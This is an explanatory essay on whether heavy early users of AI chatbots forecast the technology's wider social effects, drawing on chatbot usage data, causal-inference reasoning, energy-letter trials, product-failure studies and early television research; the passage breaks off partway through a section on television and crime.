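# Heavy early users as leading indicators of AI's social effects

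## What it means to read the future from heavy early users

Some people adopt a new technology well before everyone else, and some use it far more than everyone else. Researchers, companies and journalists have long studied both groups to learn what a technology will do once it has spread through society. They did so with television, the home internet, online games and social media, and have done so with AI chatbots since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This practice treats heavy early users as a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before the outcome it is used to predict. If the indicator is reliable, a government can learn about a harm before most people encounter it. Otherwise, the government may prepare for a problem that only ever affects a few enthusiasts, or overlook one that the enthusiasts never had.

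### Early users, heavy users and two forecasts

"Early" and "heavy" describe different things, although writers often conflate them. An early user takes up a technology well before most of its eventual users. A heavy user is near the top of the distribution of use, measured by time, messages or days active, regardless of when they started. Someone who opened a ChatGPT account in December 2022 and asks for a recipe once a month is an early but light user, while a student who joined last week and talks to the chatbot for four hours a night is a late but heavy one. Tenure, the length of time a person has been using the technology, is distinct from both.

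Who counts as a heavy user depends on the measure. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) followed 2,635 users of an AI tool for searching patients' records, and defined power users as the 20% who ran the most tasks per active day. They accounted for 59% of all tasks. Yet 12% of these power users used the tool on only one day, so they would not count as heavy users if measured by days active.

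Early use and heavy use support different forecasts. One might call the first the adopter forecast, which predicts that people who join later will respond to the technology as earlier joiners did. The second, the intensity forecast, predicts that ordinary users will one day use the technology as much as heavy users do now, and will then experience what heavy users experience now. The intensity forecast therefore combines a claim about how much people will use the technology with a claim about how that much use will affect them, and either claim could be wrong even if the other is right.

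A whole population can adopt a technology but rarely use it, or existing users can double their hours while no new users join. The health-records tool partly followed the second pattern just before its official launch. From one week to the next, the number of tasks rose by 55%, while the number of active users rose by 9% and the number of first-time users fell slightly.

Forecasts of this sort often appear in passing at the end of survey reports. Gallup's *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?* compared Americans by how often they used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and music. It found that 71% of daily users regarded AI as just another technological advance that people will learn to use for their benefit, compared with 35% of people who never used it. Gallup inferred that as usage expands, "acceptance may follow". This inference holds only if frequent use caused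 the favourable view and will have the same effect on today's non-users.

Other evidence is hard to reconcile with it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, found that younger adults used AI more, but that those under 30 were also more likely than older adults to expect it to harm them and society. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* noted in July 2026 that trust in AI had fallen as adoption rose. Opinion might have worsened further if fewer people had tried a chatbot. Still, nobody should have taken the 36-point gap between daily users and non-users as a measure of how far opinion would move.

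### How many people use AI, and how unevenly

OpenAI announced in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, including those on business plans, as Faisal reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimated that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI of any brand in the first quarter of the year, with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. The world figure was 18.8% by the second quarter, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

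Pew found that about half of American adults use chatbots, a good deal higher than Microsoft's figure for the US. Microsoft estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product during a given quarter, whereas Pew asked adults of all ages whether they use chatbots and how often. Frequency of use matters more here. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 51% of adults never use a chatbot, 25% use one several times a week or less, 8% about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% almost constantly.

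Company data show a similar pattern. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans calculated from OpenAI's year-end promotion that 80% of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. This somewhat understates the daily use of people who joined partway through the year, since they had less time to reach 1,000. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) found that, among subscribers to the same paid plan, the model generated seven times as much reasoning text for the subscriber at the 95th percentile as for the median subscriber. Another OpenAI study, reported by LeadDev, a publication for software managers, looked at employees whose firms pay for ChatGPT. The 95th-percentile worker sent six times as many messages as the median worker, and 17 times as many about coding.

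### Why the intensity forecast matters more for chatbots

The United States now has more light users who might become heavy users than non-users who are about to start. Gottfried and colleagues asked people who do not use chatbots whether they would do so in the next 12 months. Only 5% thought it highly likely and another 16% somewhat likely. Together these people make up roughly 11% of all adults, while adults who use a chatbot once a day or less make up 33%. The effects of chatbots on Americans over the next year or two will depend more on how these light users change their habits than on who else signs up.

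Use per person is also growing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) tracked a sample of accounts opened from October 2025 onwards and found that, six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages per day than at the start. The sample excluded people who sent nothing in their first 28 days, so it overrepresents those who took to the product. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the number of ChatGPT messages grew faster than the number of users between June 2024 and June 2025. OpenAI's stated purpose in *Ending the Capability Overhang* is to move typical users towards the deeper use of its heaviest users.

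Typical users may not reach the level of today's heavy users. The 95th-percentile worker sends about six times as many messages as the median worker. Even if the median worker's use kept growing by half every six months, which nothing guarantees, reaching that level would take a little over two years, and heavy users' own use may grow in the meantime. Among firms, the gap has been widening. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the tenth of firms that use its AI most generated 2.6 times as much output per user as typical firms in January 2026 and 8.3 times as much by the middle of the year. Over the same period, coding agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, came to produce most of the output. The heaviest users are therefore partly using a different product, and a typical user who one day reaches today's heavy volume may be using AI in a different way, with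 different effects.

Forecasting how later adopters will respond to AI still matters, because four in five working-age people worldwide do not yet use generative AI and the newcomers already differ from those who came first. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the share of users with typically feminine names, among those whose names suggest a gender, rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. People over 35 were also gaining share in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). A health ministry in a country where 10% of people use chatbots, for example, still most needs to know how later adopters will respond.

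### Adopter categories and lead users

Much of the vocabulary for early users comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). Rogers ordered people by when they adopted an innovation, treated the dates as a bell curve, and divided the curve at whole standard deviations from the average date. The first 2.5% are innovators, and the next 13.5% are early adopters. The next 34%, up to the average date, are the early majority. The 34% after that are the late majority, and the last 16% are laggards.

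The categories depend only on when people adopt something, not on how much they use it. The percentages are also shares of everyone who eventually adopts, so nobody can say for certain whether a given user counts as early until the spread is over. If nearly all American adults end up using chatbots, then today's users, about half the population, are the innovators, early adopters and early majority. If use levels off at 60% of adults, the same people already include nearly all of the late majority.

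In *Lead Users* (1986), Eric von Hippel, a professor of management at MIT, made the bolder claim that companies could forecast needs by studying lead users, people whose strong needs today will become general in a market months or years later. Companies usually ask customers what they want, but most customers have no experience with very new kinds of product. Familiarity with existing products makes this worse. Psychological experiments reviewed in von Hippel's *The Sources of Innovation* (1988) had found that the more recently people have used an object in the ordinary way, the harder they find it to think of a new use for it. Lead users could serve as a "need-forecasting laboratory", and since they often try to meet their needs themselves, they might also supply designs.

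Urban and von Hippel (1986) applied the method successfully to software for designing printed circuit boards, a field that was then changing fast. They identified lead users, built new product concepts from what these users told them, and tested the concepts with a representative sample of users, who strongly preferred them. This test was important because what suited the lead users might not have suited ordinary users.

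Von Hippel's idea concerns needs, and he did not claim that the first people to need a technology will also be the first to suffer from it. There are reasons to doubt that they will. Lead users know about an unmet need because it gets in the way of something they are trying to do, but people may not notice a slow loss of sleep or friends, or may put it down to something else. Needs also belong to individuals, whereas some social effects fall on people who never use the technology, or appear only once most of a community has adopted it. Studying a few early users cannot reveal those effects. Lead users are also, by definition, people whose needs later become general, so their needs are certain to predict the market, but researchers still have the hard job of identifying them beforehand.

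### Four tests of a forecast

Deciding whether heavy early users gave a true warning about a technology is easier if we judge the direction, size, kind and timing of the effect separately.

Direction is the easiest test for a leading indicator to pass. Heavy early users pass it if they become lonelier, for example, or better informed, and the wider public later moves the same way. Since there are only two ways to move, a guess would often pass too.

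The size of an effect is harder to predict because it depends on the dose-response, which is how the effect changes with the amount of use. Suppose heavy users send six times as many messages as the median user and suffer some harm. If harm rises in proportion to use, the median user suffers a sixth as much. If harm sets in only above a threshold, the median user may suffer none. If the first few minutes of use each day cause most of the harm, the median user may already suffer nearly all of it. Heavy users look the same in all three cases. Policymakers also have to distinguish the effect on each person from the total effect, since a slight effect on a billion people can outweigh a severe one on a hundred thousand.

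The kind of effect means which outcome changes and in whom. A study of adult hobbyists might correctly find that a technology makes them sleep less, while the harm that later concerns governments is to children's schoolwork. The study would be right about the direction, since things got worse, but it would have led people to look at the wrong outcome in the wrong group.

The evidence has to appear while somebody can still act on it, before habits settle and the product becomes hard to change. The relevant date is when the finding became public and credible, which can be years after the first heavy user ran into difficulty. A correct study comes too late to serve as a warning if most households already own the technology when it is published.

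### How researchers look for effects

The evidence comes mostly from five research designs, and they differ in which forecast they can support.

The easiest method is the heavy-light comparison, in which researchers measure the same outcome in heavy and light users at one moment and treat the gap as an effect of use. Gallup's 71% versus 35% is an example. The gap may equally reflect differences between the groups that existed before anyone started using AI, which is known as a selection effect.

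A panel measures the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see what happens when a person's use goes up. That makes it the natural design for checking the intensity forecast. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing data from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024, so it covers households before and after ChatGPT's release.

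In a staggered rollout, a technology reaches different places at different times, and researchers compare places that have it with places that don't have it yet. This comparison captures effects on whole communities, including people who don't use the technology. It worked better for broadcasting than it does for chatbots, because few places lack access when anyone with a browser can open a new service on the same day.

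A deactivation experiment randomly assigns some users to stop using a service for a set period and compares them with users who continue. Random assignment removes the selection effect. But the experiment measures only how stopping affects existing users during the trial, while everyone around them carries on as before. This need not be the reverse of the effect of starting.

Usage records are logs of what people did, collected by the AI company, by software on the user's device or from users who donate their histories. They don't rely on memory, but each kind has gaps. Blank and colleagues point out that surveys capture a single moment and that respondents may under-report their use of AI, while a chatbot company's logs contain little about the rest of a user's life. Their own browsing data left out mobile phones. Donated histories cover only people who volunteer. The 1,252 people in India,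 Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their full ChatGPT records for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) were all doing paid micro-work online.

Heavy users are also overrepresented in records unless the analyst corrects for it, because they produce most of the material. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that the people in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, behaved most like the highly active users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. This imbalance can distort totals. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that 34% of the chatbot conversations it examined involved writing fiction, but 2% of the fiction writers accounted for more than 80% of those conversations. Counting only one conversation per user reduced fiction's share to 7.1%.

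## Why early heavy users may not resemble those who follow

Even with a complete and unbiased record of what heavy early users did, a forecaster would still need to work out how much of the difference between these users and other people is due to AI, and whether AI will have the same effect on people who start later or use it less. A researcher can answer the first question with a flawless experiment and still be badly wrong about the second.

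### From a gap between groups to a forecast

Suppose researchers measure loneliness with a questionnaire on which a higher score means a lonelier person. Everyone has two potential scores. Y(1) is the score they would have as a heavy user of some technology, and Y(0) is the score they would have if they never used it. Researchers can observe only one of the two for any person at a given time. When they compare heavy users with non-users, they see Y(1) for the heavy users and Y(0) for the non-users. The gap between the two averages has two parts:

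> observed gap = effect of use on heavy users + selection effect

Writing E[… | heavy] for the average among heavy users, this is:

> E[Y(1) | heavy] − E[Y(0) | non-user] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | heavy] + (E[Y(0) | heavy] − E[Y(0) | non-user])

The selection effect is how much the two groups would have differed in loneliness if nobody had used the technology. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that this difference can be arbitrarily large unless researchers assign use at random.

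Selection can even make a beneficial treatment look harmful. A textbook chapter, *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, describes ten imaginary cancer patients and a perfect doctor, who gives each patient whichever of surgery or chemotherapy will keep them alive longer. The five surgery patients live an average of 4.4 years longer than they would have with chemotherapy. Yet they live an average of 0.4 years less than the five chemotherapy patients, because their cancers respond badly to chemotherapy. If all ten had received it, the surgery patients would have died 4.8 years sooner than the others, and surgery makes up only 4.4 of those years. Comparing the two groups would therefore wrongly suggest that surgery shortens lives. Recommending surgery for everybody because it gave these five patients 4.4 more years would also do harm, since it would have shortened the chemotherapy patients' lives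 by an average of 3.2 years.

The cleverer observer's mistake was to assume that an effect on one group would hold for another. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, calls the assumption that would justify this step "external unconfoundedness" and writes it as:

> Dᵢ ⊥ (Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)) | Xᵢ

Here i stands for a person. D is 1 if that person belongs to the group researchers studied and 0 if they belong to the group the forecast is about. X is everything the researchers measured about the person, such as age and income, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". The formula means that among people who match on everything measured, knowing whether someone was in the studied group doesn't help predict how much the technology would change them. A World Bank blog post describes the same condition as requiring that no unmeasured characteristic both influences the effect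 and differs between the two groups.

The assumption can hold even if heavy users are lonelier than other people to begin with, but not if there is an unmeasured difference in how strongly the two groups respond. Allcott also requires overlap, meaning the study must include some people of every kind the forecast covers. A study of single men in their twenties cannot support a forecast for retired couples without a further assumption about how the two compare.

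Allcott treats each site where a programme might run as a combination of a population, the programme as people there receive it, and the surrounding economy. When researchers extrapolate from many randomly chosen sites, the differences between sites only have to average out. The early years of a technology are more like a single site, even with millions of users, because they come with one set of people, one version of the product and one state of society, all of which can change.

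### A worked example

An invented example shows how far the corrections can move a forecast. Heavy users of a new app score 8 points worse than non-users on a loneliness scale. A newspaper reports this as the effect of the app, and its readers conclude that the country will be 8 points lonelier once everyone has it. But a survey from before the app's release shows that the same people already scored 5 points worse, which leaves 3 points as the effect on heavy users. Ordinary users spend a third as much time on the app, and if harm is proportional to time, this brings the effect down to 1 point. They also respond half as strongly to each hour, perhaps because the app takes them away from television and not from their friends. That leaves half a point:

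> (8 − 5) × 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.5

The forecast is now a sixteenth of the newspaper's figure, although no single correction looks extreme. The heavy users' own 3 points are still real. Analysts seldom know any of these numbers well, and the forecast is sensitive to all of them. If only 2 of the original 8 points predate the app, for example, the forecast doubles to 1 point.

### How the people differ

In the example, a selection effect of 5 points makes the forecast too high. Selection effects can also make a forecast too low, depending on how early users differed from others beforehand. Suppose the first families to buy a television were richer than their neighbours and their children did better at school. If television then lowered their children's marks until they matched those of the neighbours' children, a comparison would show no harm. When the effect is a benefit, a head start makes it look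 larger than it is. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that the first US public companies to adopt ChatGPT were larger and more highly valued than the average firm. Anyone who compared their value with that of other companies would credit ChatGPT with an advantage the adopters already had.

Selection on gains is a different problem, and it remains even when researchers have measured the effect on early users perfectly. People tend to adopt a technology early because it affects them more than it would affect others. Forecasts based on early users therefore usually overstate the benefits for later users, but they can understate them if the people with most to gain are slow to hear about the technology or can't get it. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports online retail experiments in which shoppers with less experience of the platform benefited more from generative AI,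 so a forecast based on the most experienced shoppers would have been too low.

Because of selection on gains, harms among early users could overstate or understate harms among later ones. Whatever attracts people to a technology may also make them vulnerable to it. For example, someone with only two friends may be drawn to a chatbot for company and has more to lose if it displaces one of them. But enthusiasts often know a technology's faults well, while people who join later may trust it too much.

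A curved dose-response relationship can also make the forecast too low or too high. The worked example assumed that a third of the use causes a third of the harm. If the first hour of the day causes most of the harm, a third of the use might cause two-thirds of it, and the forecast should be 1 point instead of 0.5. If harm begins only above the level of ordinary use, the forecast should be zero.

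People who dislike a technology tend to leave, so a study of established users misses them. Suppose a hundred people start using an app, and forty find that it makes them miserable and quit within a month. A researcher who arrives a year later will meet sixty fairly contented people. A forecast based on those sixty will overstate benefits and understate harms, because the app will also make forty of the next hundred users miserable. If the people who suffer most are instead those who cannot stop, the forecast will overstate harms. Problematic users will make up a growing share of heavy users as others leave, and the group will look worse off than a typical newcomer will be.

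Short studies can exaggerate effects for a related reason, which is that they over-represent frequent users. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) shows this for experiments in which software companies test new features on some of their users. Suppose a website has 200 users, half of whom visit every day, while the other half have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day experiment includes about 150 people, two-thirds of them daily visitors. Doubling the experiment's length only halves the bias. In a simulated 14-day test, the estimated effect was about 7% too high, and about 11% too high when the simulation included a novelty effect, meaning that people reacted most strongly to the feature while it was new to them. The bias is worse when the less frequent users visit more rarely. One week of Copilot usage records would miss about four in five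 of the people who have a one-in-thirty chance of opening the assistant on any given day.

### How the product and society change

Later users often receive a different product under the same name. In a medical example that Allcott describes, two large trials in the 1990s of a surgical procedure for hardened neck arteries accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The procedure was relatively effective in the trials, and its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and some of their patients might have done better on drugs. The forecast of the procedure's benefit was too high because most patients did not get the operation that the trials had tested.

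Chatbots often change quickly, so a forecast of harm based on early users can turn out too high or too low. A company may fix whatever was hurting those users, perhaps because researchers had studied them. It may also make the product more absorbing or sell it to children. A careful study of people who talked to a chatbot for hours a day in 2023 describes how they responded to a model that its maker has since replaced several times.

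Society also changes once most people use a technology. The formula for the gap assumes that each person's loneliness depends only on their own use, which is unlikely. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) reports that some users of companion apps found human relationships demanding by comparison. One of them wrote of the app Replika, "I don't really see the need for having a social circle". If this person stops calling their friends, the friends lose some company too, even if they have never used a chatbot. The effect on others is small when a city has only a few such people, but it might be larger if every circle of friends included a few.

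Suppose almost everyone in the country now uses the app at the ordinary level. Each person's own use adds half a point of loneliness, as forecast, but friends have also become less available, which adds 4 points for everybody. The app's true effect is 4.5 points, nine times the forecast and more than the 3 points that heavy use added for heavy users. Comparing individuals within the country would not reveal this, because the 4 points affect users and non-users alike. Someone who gives up the app improves by half a point, but their friends are still busy, and the few remaining non-users have lost their friends' company too. Even a perfect deactivation experiment would therefore put the effect at 0.5 points. Researchers would have to compare whole communities with and without the app, as a staggered rollout allows, or follow the country over time and rule out other causes.

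The 4 points are made up, but economists have measured a society-wide effect on friendships from a very different innovation. In *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit Markets*, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues studied 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, 43 of which gained access to microfinance (small loans from a formal lender). Social networks shrank more in those 43 villages than in the rest. Even households unlikely to borrow lost links with each other. Comparing borrowers with their non-borrowing neighbours would have understated the loss of links, because it would have counted the neighbours as unaffected.

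Society-wide effects can also make the early forecast too high. Some participants in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* were uncomfortable telling other people about their chatbots, and one participant's family and friends complained about the amount of use. If part of early users' distress comes from doing something others find strange, that part should fade as the habit becomes common. Schools, parents and employers may also learn to manage a technology they were unprepared for at first.

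### How early results misled in 111 energy trials

Researchers can rarely check a forecast from early participants against what later happened to everyone else. Allcott could because the company Opower ran the same programme repeatedly, nearly always as a randomised trial. Electricity utilities paid Opower to send households a two-page letter that compared their electricity use with that of the 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size and suggested ways to save. By February 2013, Opower had run 111 trials at 58 American utilities, covering 8.6 million households, or about one in twelve in the country.

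Allcott used detailed records on the 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average effect at the next 101. The letters had reduced electricity use by 1.67% at the first ten, and Allcott adjusted for known differences between the early and later households in two ways. One method assumed that savings rise in a straight line with characteristics such as home size, and predicted savings of 1.92%. The other reweighted the early households so that, on average, they matched the later ones, and predicted 1.66%. The later sites saved 1.26%, so the predictions were too high by 0.66 and 0.41 percentage points, or roughly a half and a third. For a national programme, the error would be worth between $560 million and $920 million of electricity in the first year.

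Conditions were good for a forecast because the early sample was very large and came from ten places around the country, the trials were randomised, and the letter hardly varied from site to site. The statistical adjustments still failed, and the straight-line method made the forecast less accurate. Homes with electric heating responded more strongly to the letters, and there were more of them at later sites, so the method raised its prediction when it should have lowered it. The predictions for individual sites did not correlate with the actual results.

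Part of the explanation is that utilities began with the households most likely to respond. Heavy users of electricity have more to cut, and a letter saying they use more than their neighbours gives them a reason to cut it. Many utilities therefore chose high-usage households for the first letters, which was a sensible way to spend a limited budget, and expanded to others if the programme worked. On average, each new site at the same utility saved 0.09 percentage points less than the one before, and a good part of this decline disappears once Allcott accounts for households' electricity use.

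Other causes were accidental. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the programme worked, and their customers saved less, perhaps because they paid less attention to letters from the company. Neither Opower nor the utilities knew much at the outset about which places would respond best, so the early sites could be unrepresentative without anyone choosing them for their results. Together, the utility characteristics that Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline between earlier and later sites.

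The earliest evidence was the most misleading. Before Opower's programme began, researchers tested the idea by hanging comparisons of energy use on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb. The effects there were three to six times as large as those at Opower's first ten sites.

Early results got the direction right, since the letters reduced electricity use at all 111 sites. They were also much more accurate than evidence without randomisation. When Allcott ignored the control groups and compared households' electricity use before and after the letters started, the estimated reduction at the first ten sites was 2.92%, against a true figure of 1.67%. This error is about twice the larger of the two forecasting errors. Studies of heavy early users of a technology often lack randomisation and also extrapolate, so they risk both kinds of error.

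The comparison with chatbots is imperfect, because utilities enrolled households automatically and only about 0.6% opted out in the first year. People choose whether to use a chatbot, and Allcott notes that selection on gains could be stronger or weaker when individuals choose than when managers choose for them. Random sampling would probably still help. Even a fairly small random sample of the 111 sites would have predicted the overall average better than the same number of early sites. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) offers a method of choosing sites when researchers already know which differences are likely to matter. Researchers can't randomly sample a technology's future users, but they can offer it to randomly chosen non-users and see how they respond.

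### Early customers whose enthusiasm predicts failure

The Opower households were unrepresentative but still informative, because they responded as later households did, only more strongly. Some other early users' choices suggest the opposite of what will happen. *Harbingers of Failure* (Anderson, Lin and colleagues, 2015) found customers who reliably bought new products that later flopped.

The data came from the loyalty-card records of 127,925 customers of a large American convenience store chain, and covered more than ten million transactions between November 2003 and November 2005. During that time the customers bought 8,809 new products, from hair mousse to sugar-free biscuits. A product counted as a success if the stores still sold it three years after its introduction, and only 40% succeeded.

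Anderson and colleagues first calculated what share of each customer's new-product purchases had been flops, using products introduced up to July 2004. They sorted customers into four groups by this share, which was at most a quarter in the lowest group and more than two-thirds in the highest. They then tested whether each group's purchases in a product's first 15 weeks could predict whether that product would flop, using 2,953 products introduced over the following year.

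Each additional sale to a customer in the lowest group was associated with a rise of 1.1 percentage points in a product's chance of survival, and each additional sale to the highest group with a fall of 2.6 points. The model implies that a product would have a 39.5% chance of survival before any sales. After 100 sales, the chance would be 71.8% if half went to the lowest group and 0.7% if half went to the highest, a difference that a manager looking only at total sales would miss.

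Anderson and colleagues used the name "harbingers" for the two groups of customers with the most flops among their purchases. They calculated that when harbingers' share of a product's early sales rises from 25% to 50%, its chance of success falls by about 31%. The drop was 56% when they classified customers only by products bought at least three times, the nearest thing in these data to heavy use. Someone who keeps buying an odd drink probably has unusual tastes, while a single purchase may just reflect curiosity. Harbingers were also more likely to choose established products that few other people bought, which fits this explanation, although the data cannot show where the tastes came from.

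The method improved forecasts but was still often wrong. On products held back for testing, assuming that every product would fail was right 54.1% of the time. Using total early sales raised this only to 55.0%, and knowing which customers had bought the product raised it to 61.4%. In *The Surprising Breadth of Harbingers of Failure*, Simester, Tucker and Yang (2019) found whole zip codes of harbingers, whose residents also bought unpopular products at a second retailer and gave money to congressional candidates who were less likely to win. They tracked households that moved and concluded that this clustering was due more to where such people choose to live than to neighbours influencing one another.

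Product failure is different from harm to people, so these studies cannot show whom a technology will harm first. They do show that some early users are better predictors of everyone else's behavior than others, and that past choices can be used to tell them apart. Von Hippel's lead users and the harbingers both adopt early and have unusual needs or tastes, but other people later come to share those of the lead users. According to *Innovation, Harbingers of Failure and Success*, the Marketing Science Institute's notice of a talk by Anderson, about a third of buyers are harbingers of failure and about half tend to buy products that succeed. Researchers studying a new chatbot's devoted early users would therefore do well to ask what else those users adopted early and whether it became popular.

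## Television: the first set owners and the households that followed, 1948 to the 1980s

Researchers began interviewing television owners when few people had a set, so we can compare what the first owners reported with what happened over the next thirty years. In 1948 the advertising agency Cunningham & Walsh began annual surveys of New Brunswick, New Jersey, which it chose as a typical American town and called "Videotown". The town then had 267 television sets, 54 of them in bars and restaurants (TV Guide, 1955). By 1957 almost 93% of its families owned a set. *The Age of Television*, by the sociologist Leo Bogart (1956), brought the Videotown results together with dozens of other surveys.

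### Who bought first, and how much they watched

Bogart found that the people who listened to the radio most were the first to buy television sets and became the heaviest viewers. Heavy listeners also tended to go to the cinema more and read more newspapers and magazines. Money also affected who bought a set. Television Digest (1954) reported that 72% of television owners in Videotown had a car in 1954, compared with 33% of other families.

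Early buyers still watched more television than later buyers years after getting their sets. When Cunningham & Walsh surveyed Videotown in 1955, people in homes that bought a set before 1951 watched an average of 12.2 hours over the five weekday evenings. Those who bought in 1952 watched 10.9 hours, and those who bought in 1954 watched 5.7. Novelty should have made the newer owners watch more, since families were usually most absorbed in television during their first few weeks with a set.

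Average viewing rose as the less enthusiastic households bought sets, though anyone who saw these figures in 1955 might have expected it to fall. The ratings company A. C. Nielsen estimated that the average television home watched for 4.5 hours a day in 1950 and 4.9 in 1955. *Television and Voter Turnout*, by the economist Matthew Gentzkow (2006), gives just over five hours for 1960 and more than six by 1975.

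Later buyers in Videotown also caught up. Broadcasting Telecasting's *Videotown Gets Choosy About TV* (1957) reported that viewing had settled into a habit and most of the excitement had gone. By then, people in homes that had no set before 1954 watched about 11 hours over the weekday evenings. Homes with a longer history of television had the set on for just under 4 hours an evening, modestly more than the 3 hours 23 minutes in newer television homes. Later buyers caught up partly because they now included newly married people who had picked up their viewing habits in older television homes.

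The 5.7-hour figure is also somewhat suspect. Cunningham & Walsh later gave 13.2 hours as the 1955 average for everyone in television homes, as high as the figure for the keenest group of buyers. The agency must have calculated the two differently.

In the third edition of his book, Bogart (1972) gave a reason why average viewing did not fall as television spread. Richer people could afford sets first, but people watch less as their income and education rise because they have other ways to spend an evening. The first owners' taste for broadcasting therefore made them watch more than later owners, while their wealth made them watch less. A forecaster who considered only their enthusiasm would have underestimated later viewing.

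The intensity forecast, that ordinary users will come to behave as heavy users do now, was partly right. In April 1955 Nielsen divided television homes into fifths by how much they watched. The top fifth had the set on for almost nine hours a day, the next fifth for just over six, and the average home for just under five. Twenty years later, the average home watched about as much as the second fifth had in 1955, which was only about a quarter of the way from the 1955 average to the top fifth's level. These figures are hours per household, which can rise without any one person watching more if a home has a second set. The number of homes with more than one set more than tripled during the 1960s.

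### How selection hid a fall in reading

Early television owners read so much that simply comparing them with non-owners could make television appear to encourage reading. In Atlanta in 1951, about half of television owners read three or more magazines, compared with a third of non-owners. Yet 38% of owners said they were reading magazines less than they had a year earlier, compared with 30% of non-owners.

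A study in Oklahoma City shows how the loss could stay hidden. A researcher named Lawton asked residents about their reading before the city's first station opened in 1949, and again six months and a year afterwards. Bogart gives the average number of books they read per month:

| | People who bought a set | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Before television | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Six months after | 0.33 | 0.20 |
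| One year after | 0.15 | 0.29 |

After six months, television owners were reading about two-fifths less than before, but they had started so far ahead of their neighbours that they still read considerably more books. A simple comparison of the two groups would have revealed the decline only after a year, when it had grown large enough to eliminate the owners' initial lead.

The best study of this kind was done in Fort Wayne, Indiana, in 1953 and 1954. Thomas Coffin directed it for the broadcaster NBC, and interviewers visited 6,554 homes just before the town got its own station and again six months later. Magazine reading fell from 17 minutes a day to 10 among people who bought a set between the visits, while it rose from 16 minutes to 17 among people who remained almost entirely unexposed to television. If the buyers' reading would otherwise have changed in the same way, television reduced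 it by about eight minutes a day, or nearly half. NBC had an interest in this result because it competed with magazines for advertising, but the before-and-after design makes the finding hard to dismiss.

By 1953 television had become a mass medium, and people in Fort Wayne who bought their first set had not read much more before buying than those who held out. A comparison made only after the station opened would have been nearly right there, although the same method had failed in Oklahoma City four years earlier. Existing differences between buyers and non-buyers distorted such comparisons most when television was newest, which is also when a forecast would have been most useful.

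In Coffin's 1952 survey of New York, television owners spent 47 minutes a day on newspapers and non-owners spent 50. The gap was wider among people who had left education after grammar school (40 minutes against 48) than among those who had been to college (51 against 53). The first owners were better educated than average, so their experience would have suggested that television posed little threat to newspapers.

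### The first year with a set

Even a study that follows the same people can mislead if it stops too soon. In Videotown, the number of adults reading a magazine on a weekday evening dropped by 53% during their first year with television. It then rose slightly in 1953 and by 70% in 1954, which would bring it back to more than four-fifths of its original level. In 1956, Bogart thought magazines might recover their losses as television's novelty wore off.

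The recovery did not last. Broadcasting Telecasting reported that magazine reading in Videotown fell again in 1956 and 1957, returning to about its early-1950s level. Cinema attendance followed a similar pattern, dropping by 77% when a family bought a set, recovering to a little under two-thirds of its original level by 1955, and then slipping. The average American went to the cinema 29 times in 1946 and 5 times in 1979, according to The Wilson Quarterly. The first-year drop was a better guide to this 83% fall than the recovery that followed, although television was surely not the only cause of a decline over 33 years.

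Evening radio listening recovered only slightly after households got television. In Videotown's set-owning homes, 60% of people had listened on a weekday evening before they had television. By 1951 only 5% did, and by 1957 16% did.

Early television owners had more visitors, an effect that depended on most people not having a set. Time's *The Rumblings* described a survey of 1,580 television owners by the Duane Jones advertising agency, in which over 70% reported a noticeable increase in visitors. Many of the visitors had presumably come to watch. A survey in Kansas in 1953 found that 17% of urban families regularly watched television outside their own homes, mostly with neighbours, friends or relatives. Once those families had bought sets, they no longer had this reason to visit, so the increase that early owners accurately reported could not spread to every household.

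### What happened in places that got television early

The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, had put television stations so close together that their signals interfered. It stopped issuing licences from September 1948 to April 1952 while it redrew the map of station locations. Some places therefore had television years before others, for reasons that had little to do with the people living there. This later allowed researchers to study television's effects on a town's crime rate or its elections, which surveys of owners cannot measure.

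Hennigan, Heath and colleagues (1982), in *Impact of the Introduction of Television on Crime in the United States*, used this gap to compare FBI crime figures for places where television arrived in 1951 and places where it arrived in 1955. Each group served as the comparison when the other got television. This guards against coincidence, because unrelated events would have to raise crime in the early places and then in the late places four years later to look like an effect of television.

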